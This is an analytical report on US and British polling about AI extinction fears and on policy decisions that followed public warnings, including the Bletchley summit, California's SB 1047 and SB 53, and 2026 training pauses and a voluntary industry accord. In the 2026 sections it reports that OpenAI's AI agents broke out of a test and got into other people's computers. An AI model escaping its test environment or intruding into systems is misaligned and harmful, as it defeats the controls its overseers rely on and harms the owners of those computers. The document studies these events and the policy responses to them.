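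Some people may also agree with a statement without having thought about it. Pollsters can test for this by asking half the sample whether they agree that AI is likely to end humanity and the other half whether they agree that it is unlikely to. If 60 percent agree with the first statement and 55 percent with the second, at least 15 percent would probably have agreed with both. In late 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. This counts slightly against the idea that people agree without thinking, although people who agree with everything may also claim to know a great deal.

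SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points to another apparent contradiction: people say AI may destroy them, then ask a chatbot to draft an email. This is weaker evidence that they don't believe in the risk than their ranking of issues is. A person who gives up chatbots loses a useful tool and barely changes the risk, so even a firm believer might keep using them.

The Argument's poll can't show how many voters fit each explanation. A follow-up could ask the believers how probable they think extinction is, when they expect it, and whether they think any government could prevent it. The 6 percent figure may also be out of date, because the poll came before OpenAI disclosed the July break-out. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks opinion could shift quickly once people feel AI's effects. He compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show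 how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

### How the question affects the answer

Much of the variation between polls comes from differences in what respondents are asked to do. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. That is almost twice the 27 percent in The Argument's poll, even though The Argument's poll came later. The Argument polled only registered voters, and "destroy humanity" may suggest something less complete than extinction.

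Public concern looks more modest when people are asked for a number. In AI Impacts' test of arguments, Americans gave a median probability of 11 percent before reading any arguments, even though the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Few people would call an 11 percent chance "likely". Either that sample was unusually calm, or some people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely would give a fairly low probability if asked for one.

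Answers are also hard to interpret when a survey offers ranges. In a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), conducted before ChatGPT existed, 573 Americans chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years. The average is about 44 percent, calculated from the midpoint of each range and the shares published in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. The most popular range was 40 to 60 percent, labelled "equally likely as unlikely". Some who chose it may have meant that they had no idea, although the survey did offer "I don't know". The high average for "harm" also reveals little about extinction, because only 15 percent thought the harm would be catastrophic if it came, compared with 38 percent for weapons of mass destruction.

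In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war led with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 and a pandemic with 26. Because respondents could choose only three, someone very worried about AI could still leave it out in favor of more familiar dangers.

Polls can get different results even when they ask about the same sentence. In 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in one survey, and 59 percent of adults did in another. A year later, about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The samples, dates and perhaps the answer options differed. Agreement is also a poor measure of how likely people think extinction is, since someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could easily think it deserves attention.

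Answers to policy questions depend on the options offered. The Politico poll found that 48 percent would pause AI development and 31 percent would let it continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose slowing down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing may prefer slowing down when that is an option. This fits the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

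Adding arguments to a poll question can have little effect on the answers. In 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favour and 60 percent with arguments on both sides.

### Reasons in people's own words

Open-ended questions can show why people answer as they do. In 2023, researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and why. About 31 percent disagreed. The most common theme in their explanations, at 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, 22 percent that it was not a threat yet, and 9 percent that people would keep it under control.

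Much of this disagreement was therefore about priorities or timing. In total, at most 13 percent of the whole sample said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, would stay under control, wasn't capable enough, had no body or belonged in science fiction. An official who assumed that the full 31 percent dismissed the danger would be counting more than twice as many people as gave one of these reasons.

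The statement probably prompted some of these answers by listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which encourages comparison. Many people brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 percent versus 28 percent). The researchers also warn that people may invent reasons for a reaction they can't explain.

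The polls give less detail about why people are worried. The same researchers did not sort the comments of those who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. In June 2026, Public First polled people in both rich and poorer countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and that many respondents described AI "taking control". People can get this idea from films, as Theusch's answer suggests, so using the phrase doesn't show that they know the argument about machines with the wrong goals.

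### One question over three years

Comparing polls that word their questions differently can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI attitudes are rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has used the same wording each time to ask Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. The first two results are in YouGov (2023) for April and YouGov (2023) for November, the third is in MarketingProfs, and the last two are in YouGov (2025).

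| When YouGov asked | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Nearest publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Days after the open letter calling for a pause |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Six months after the statement on extinction |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | No comparable peak |
| March 2025 | Not reported | 37% | No comparable peak |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | Three months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book |

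Concern was already at 46 percent before the statement of May 2023, and slightly lower six months after it. The statement may have caused a brief rise in between, but the series shows no lasting one. Concern then fell to 36 percent by the end of 2024, although AI was improving quickly. The book can't have caused the recovery in 2025, which came before it.

The wording is also ambiguous. People may be "concerned about the possibility" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely, and reported concern could rise if either belief grew stronger. The answers can still be compared over time, provided people keep reading the question the same way.

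YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If moderates were somewhere between the two, the national figure was between 44 and 61 percent, and so at least as high as in June 2025.

If the summer's incidents and warnings had affected everyone alike, concern should have risen among conservatives too. People's politics may have affected how they interpreted the news, since President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. But YouGov's comparison covers three years, so liberals could have become more worried well before the summer.

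A second YouGov question helps fill the gap around the book's publication. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. It was 46 percent in a poll completed on 2 April 2026, more than six months after the book appeared (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September 2026, despite the events of that summer. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Both questions are about AI in general, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers.

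News about jobs is the main rival explanation for any rise in worry. The share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had already risen from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, before the July break-out and Coxon's resignation (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, particularly young adults, had become less positive about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links this wariness to jobs. People who become hostile to AI because of their job prospects may also become more willing to believe that it could kill people.

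YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a jump in the share of Britons who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of extinction, and mentions the Center for AI Safety's statement as background. The earlier survey was from February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT and the statement came out between the two surveys, so the comparison can't show how much either contributed to the increase.

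A series like YouGov's can therefore rule out some claims, such as that every wave of warnings leaves the public permanently more afraid. It can't show how much of a rise in concern is due to warnings, incidents or job losses when these occur within weeks of one another. Daily polling would separate them better. If daily polls had shown concern jumping on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, and then staying level through other news, the posts would be the most likely cause.

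### The public and the experts

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers some of the same questions that official British surveys had asked the public in 2023. Only 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave answers broadly similar to those of the other researchers.

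People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still see high risks. In a survey by Bao and colleagues that O'Donovan's team summarises, 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 other people. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. An expert and a layperson could therefore agree on a scenario's risk and still disagree about its overall value.

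One of the 71 scenarios was that AI considers humans a threat. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so about 25 would have rated this one, too few for a precise comparison. The study is much better evidence about attitudes to AI in general than about extinction.

The closest comparison between researchers and the public on extinction comes from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers and its test of arguments on the public, which both asked about extinction or disempowerment. The median estimates were almost the same, at 10 percent for researchers in December 2024 and 11 percent for the public. The public's mean was higher (24 percent against 18.3), which suggests that more of them gave very high estimates. The wording was not identical, and neither sample was fully representative.

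## Decisions that followed public warnings

Pollsters can measure what people think about AI, but researchers have to look closely at particular decisions to find out whether public opinion led a government to act. Such decisions include Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the veto of a California bill in 2024, and the agreement President Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026.

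### How to trace influence

A government that acts after a public warning may have other reasons for acting. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to check whether the warning caused the decision. They first establish the order of events, since a warning can't have caused a decision that officials had already made. They then look at what the decision-makers said and wrote at the time, and ask whether something else would have led them to the same decision.

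An internal memo can be much better evidence than a speech that a warning influenced a decision. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a warning influenced a minister's decision, and the minister then mentions the warning in a speech. There is, say, a 90 percent chance he would mention it if it had influenced him, and a 60 percent chance he would mention it anyway because it makes him look responsible. The first chance is 1.5 times the second, so by Bayes' rule her estimate rises only to 60 percent. Suppose she looks instead for an internal memo recommending the decision because of the warning. If she had a 20 percent chance of finding one when the warning mattered and a 2 percent chance when it didn't, finding it would raise her estimate from 50 to 91 percent. Failing to find one would lower the estimate only to 45 percent, because governments keep most memos secret.

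Something other than public warnings may explain why a government acted but not why it chose particular measures. Comparing those measures with what the warnings asked for can therefore help show whether the warnings influenced the decision. Researchers should also count the warnings that achieved little, such as the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research that companies did not adopt.

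### Bletchley Park

In March 2023, a UK government policy paper mentioned existential risk from AI only briefly and treated it as improbable. By October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was urging other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the declaration that 28 countries and the EU agreed there mentioned catastrophic harm.

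ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects the summit with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which had left policymakers "in a state of panic" when Prime Minister Sunak announced his plans in June. The link is less direct than this suggests, because Sunak had already discussed the subject before the Center published its statement on 30 May. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), issued the same day, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

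TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more dramatic account of the same meeting, based on two people with knowledge of it. In this account, Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and invited them to the summit. The declaration hadn't been published yet. Sunak may have seen it in advance, since the organisers had to collect signatures first, or the sources may have merged two conversations when they spoke to a reporter many months later. If he did invite them that day, the plan for a summit predated the declaration's publication. The government's account doesn't mention an invitation.

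Earlier publicity, such as the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, could still have influenced him. In April the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI", and in June the government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce. Officials had already set up the taskforce, partly to build Britain's own AI capability, and it focused more on safety after he arrived. His article may well have helped him get the job, though he also knew the industry well and had invested in several AI companies.

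Sunak got much of his advice in private. Henry de Zoete was his adviser on AI and led the British approach, including the summit (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, presented a paper on regulating the most powerful models to Sunak's advisers that summer. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told a conference of effective altruists in June that hyping apocalyptic risks was usually a poor way to persuade policymakers. If he was right, private briefings probably persuaded officials more than headlines did, though headlines may have made them more willing to listen.

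Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. ChatGPT had made AI urgent for governments, and he wanted Britain to lead on something. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought Sunak deserved credit for trying, despite criticism of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". These motives could easily explain a summit on AI, but the warnings probably explain why Sunak devoted it to the dangers of the most advanced systems.

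Of the three ways the debate might inform an official, pressure mattered most here, along with some evidence that prominent experts were worried. Experts and company heads acted first. Before Sunak chose the summit's subject, nobody seems to have asked the public what risks it would accept. The People's Panel on AI met only in the week of the summit.

Critics thought the companies had benefited. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, claimed that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and neglected present harms. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that, before the summit, ministers had dismissed the eight experts on a board once expected to hold public bodies to account for how they used algorithms. The dismissal is closer to what the distraction hypothesis predicts than any result of a headline experiment could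 be, but the timing alone doesn't show that ministers stopped attending to present harms because of extinction risk.

TIME's reporting is better evidence of who had power. The government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. Officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They thought it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies, whose cooperation the testing needed.

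The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with £100 million of public money, and had tested 16 models by January 2025. It tested at least three of them before their public launch, which previously only the companies could do. The institute often didn't publish its results or say whether the companies had acted on them, so there is better evidence that publicity helped create the institute than that it made any model safer.

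Later histories of these events should rely on records from the time where possible. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that on 8 November 2023 members of Parliament questioned Clifford about the summit, while it was fresh in his memory. Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Tools and Weapons, a podcast by Microsoft's president Brad Smith. That gives him an interest in how people remember the companies' part in these events.

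### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm co-sponsored. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

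Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did Hollywood actors and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with LeCun, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic suggested changes and, after Wiener adopted some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

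Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 used polls as arguments. In a poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, 77 percent of Californians supported making companies test their models for safety risks. In a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, only 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups could face enormous fines and that companies might leave the state. The Center asked about a benefit without mentioning any drawbacks. The governor, Gavin Newsom, could learn from these polls that people wanted safety and didn't want to lose jobs, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

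The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that small models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give people a false sense of security. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Less than two weeks before the veto, he had told a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's effect on the industry, and had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones.

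In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million. But it drops the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for disasters. It requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Since Newsom signed a law that also targets the largest models, the burden on companies seems to have mattered more to him than the size threshold, although he may also have changed his mind after reading the report on AI regulation that he commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. Li was one of the experts who led that report.

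These events support the view that publicity made action possible, even though the first bill failed. When Newsom vetoed that bill, he also announced the expert group. The group recommended more transparency, and the next law required it. New York then passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, will remain the standard companies must meet.

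Campaigners and experts acted first in California, and the companies responded. Each side tried to influence Governor Newsom, with expert letters as evidence, polls as a guide to what people would accept, and celebrities or threats to leave the state as pressure. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, which some people see as a backlash against the warnings. But the industry would have had reasons to want a single national rule even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because states had by then proposed hundreds of AI bills on subjects such as faked images and biased hiring.

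### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 warnings and decisions came within weeks or even days of one another, so their order needs particular care.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke out of a test |
| 28 July | Employees of four AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
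| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| By 14 September | Trump rejects guardrails on AI |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause after another incident |
| 29 September | Trump and six company heads sign an accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 3 December | The six companies agree deadlines for carrying out the accord |

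Coxon's posts can't have caused the August pause, which came three weeks before them. The employees' letter could have, but it did not ask any company to stop. The security incidents are a simpler explanation. A company whose agents have got into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and improve its controls, whether or not its staff sign a letter. OpenAI also cited an incident as the reason for its September pause.

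Comparing the companies gives slight evidence about whether the letter or the break-outs led to the training pauses. Of the four companies whose employees signed the letter, only OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, and both had disclosed break-outs. But both also had a larger share of employees among the signatories than Google DeepMind did, so the pattern would be much the same if the letter had led to the pauses. OpenAI's pauses seem to have been more extensive, although its share of signatories was only about a third of Anthropic's. That suggests the break-outs mattered more, but four companies are too few to settle the question.

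Publicity may have had more effect on what the companies said about the pauses. After the July disclosure, reporters and senators were watching, and a company that paused quietly risked having an employee reveal it. In this case the companies acted before the government did, mainly on evidence from their own systems.

### From guardrails to a voluntary accord

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's resignation. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The timing suggests Amodei was responding to the uproar, but he had warned about AI for years and could have been working on the essay since the summer.

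Trump first responded that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, Axios reported. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement between the parties in Congress, as the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance of a law before the November elections had almost gone.

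Two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House published an executive order with the accord. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

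The warnings probably put pressure on Trump without persuading him that the risk was large. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that he does not share the fear that AI could destroy humanity and says nobody can hold back its development. A non-binding accord let him respond to public alarm while keeping that position.

The contents of the accord support this reading. Its outside auditors resemble the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to accept. The known commitments leave out coordination on the pace of development, which Amodei also wanted, and the tools for slowing down that the employees had asked for. The incidents alone might have produced an accord about security controls, so it is hard to find anything in it that only the warnings can explain. The warnings may have affected its timing, since Trump signed it five weeks before an election.

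The administration also drew a different conclusion from the talk of superintelligence. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in the technology. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A new task force at the Justice Department will pursue foreign states and criminals who misuse AI and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everybody is also a claim that it will be extremely powerful, and a government may respond mainly to the claim about power. But Trump wanted to win the AI race well before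 September, so these decisions were not a backlash against Coxon or Amodei.

### After the November election

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They think voters gave Congress a mandate to deal with AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

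The exit poll put AI and data centres in the same question, so someone who cared only about her electricity bill would count towards the 56 percent. Voters also approved many local measures restricting data centres: more than 40 according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and about 33 out of roughly 45 according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Landes attributes those votes mainly to bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The public acted before Congress on data centres and told officials what it would not accept, but neither the exit poll nor the local votes show how many people voted out of fear of extinction.

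Some politicians have used the election to propose much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop any model training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review system exists. Violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill is still in committee.

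More modest proposals have better prospects. Leading House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

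Public pressure can put AI on every committee's agenda without producing a law. Trump's support matters because Democrats can't pass most bills or override a veto alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, at least four more than Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. With every seat filled, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, which leaves Democrats 11 short in the Senate and as many as 31 short in the House.

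The six companies met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They committed only to "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by that date. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

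### Did the warnings serve the companies?

The companies' record somewhat supports the suspicion that they prefer warnings to binding rules. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and in 2026 he signed an accord that nobody can enforce. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many AI leaders now see a crucial role for governments, but that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept.

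Pausing training costs money and helps competitors, so a company that wanted only publicity had little reason to do it. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support when its main rivals opposed it, and endorsed SB 53. These rules may have been less of a burden for Anthropic than for others, because it already did much of what they required. But they would also have applied to Anthropic if it later wanted to be less careful.

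Marketing is also a poor explanation for warnings from employees such as Coxon. Marketing explains the accord better, because the companies get credit for accepting oversight while hiring their own auditors.

The auditors' work will be better evidence than the companies' motives of whether the accord has changed what companies do. It will have done so if auditors can publish what they find, or if a company delays a model because an auditor reports a serious problem. If all six companies name an auditor by the deadline but release nothing further, outsiders won't be able to tell.
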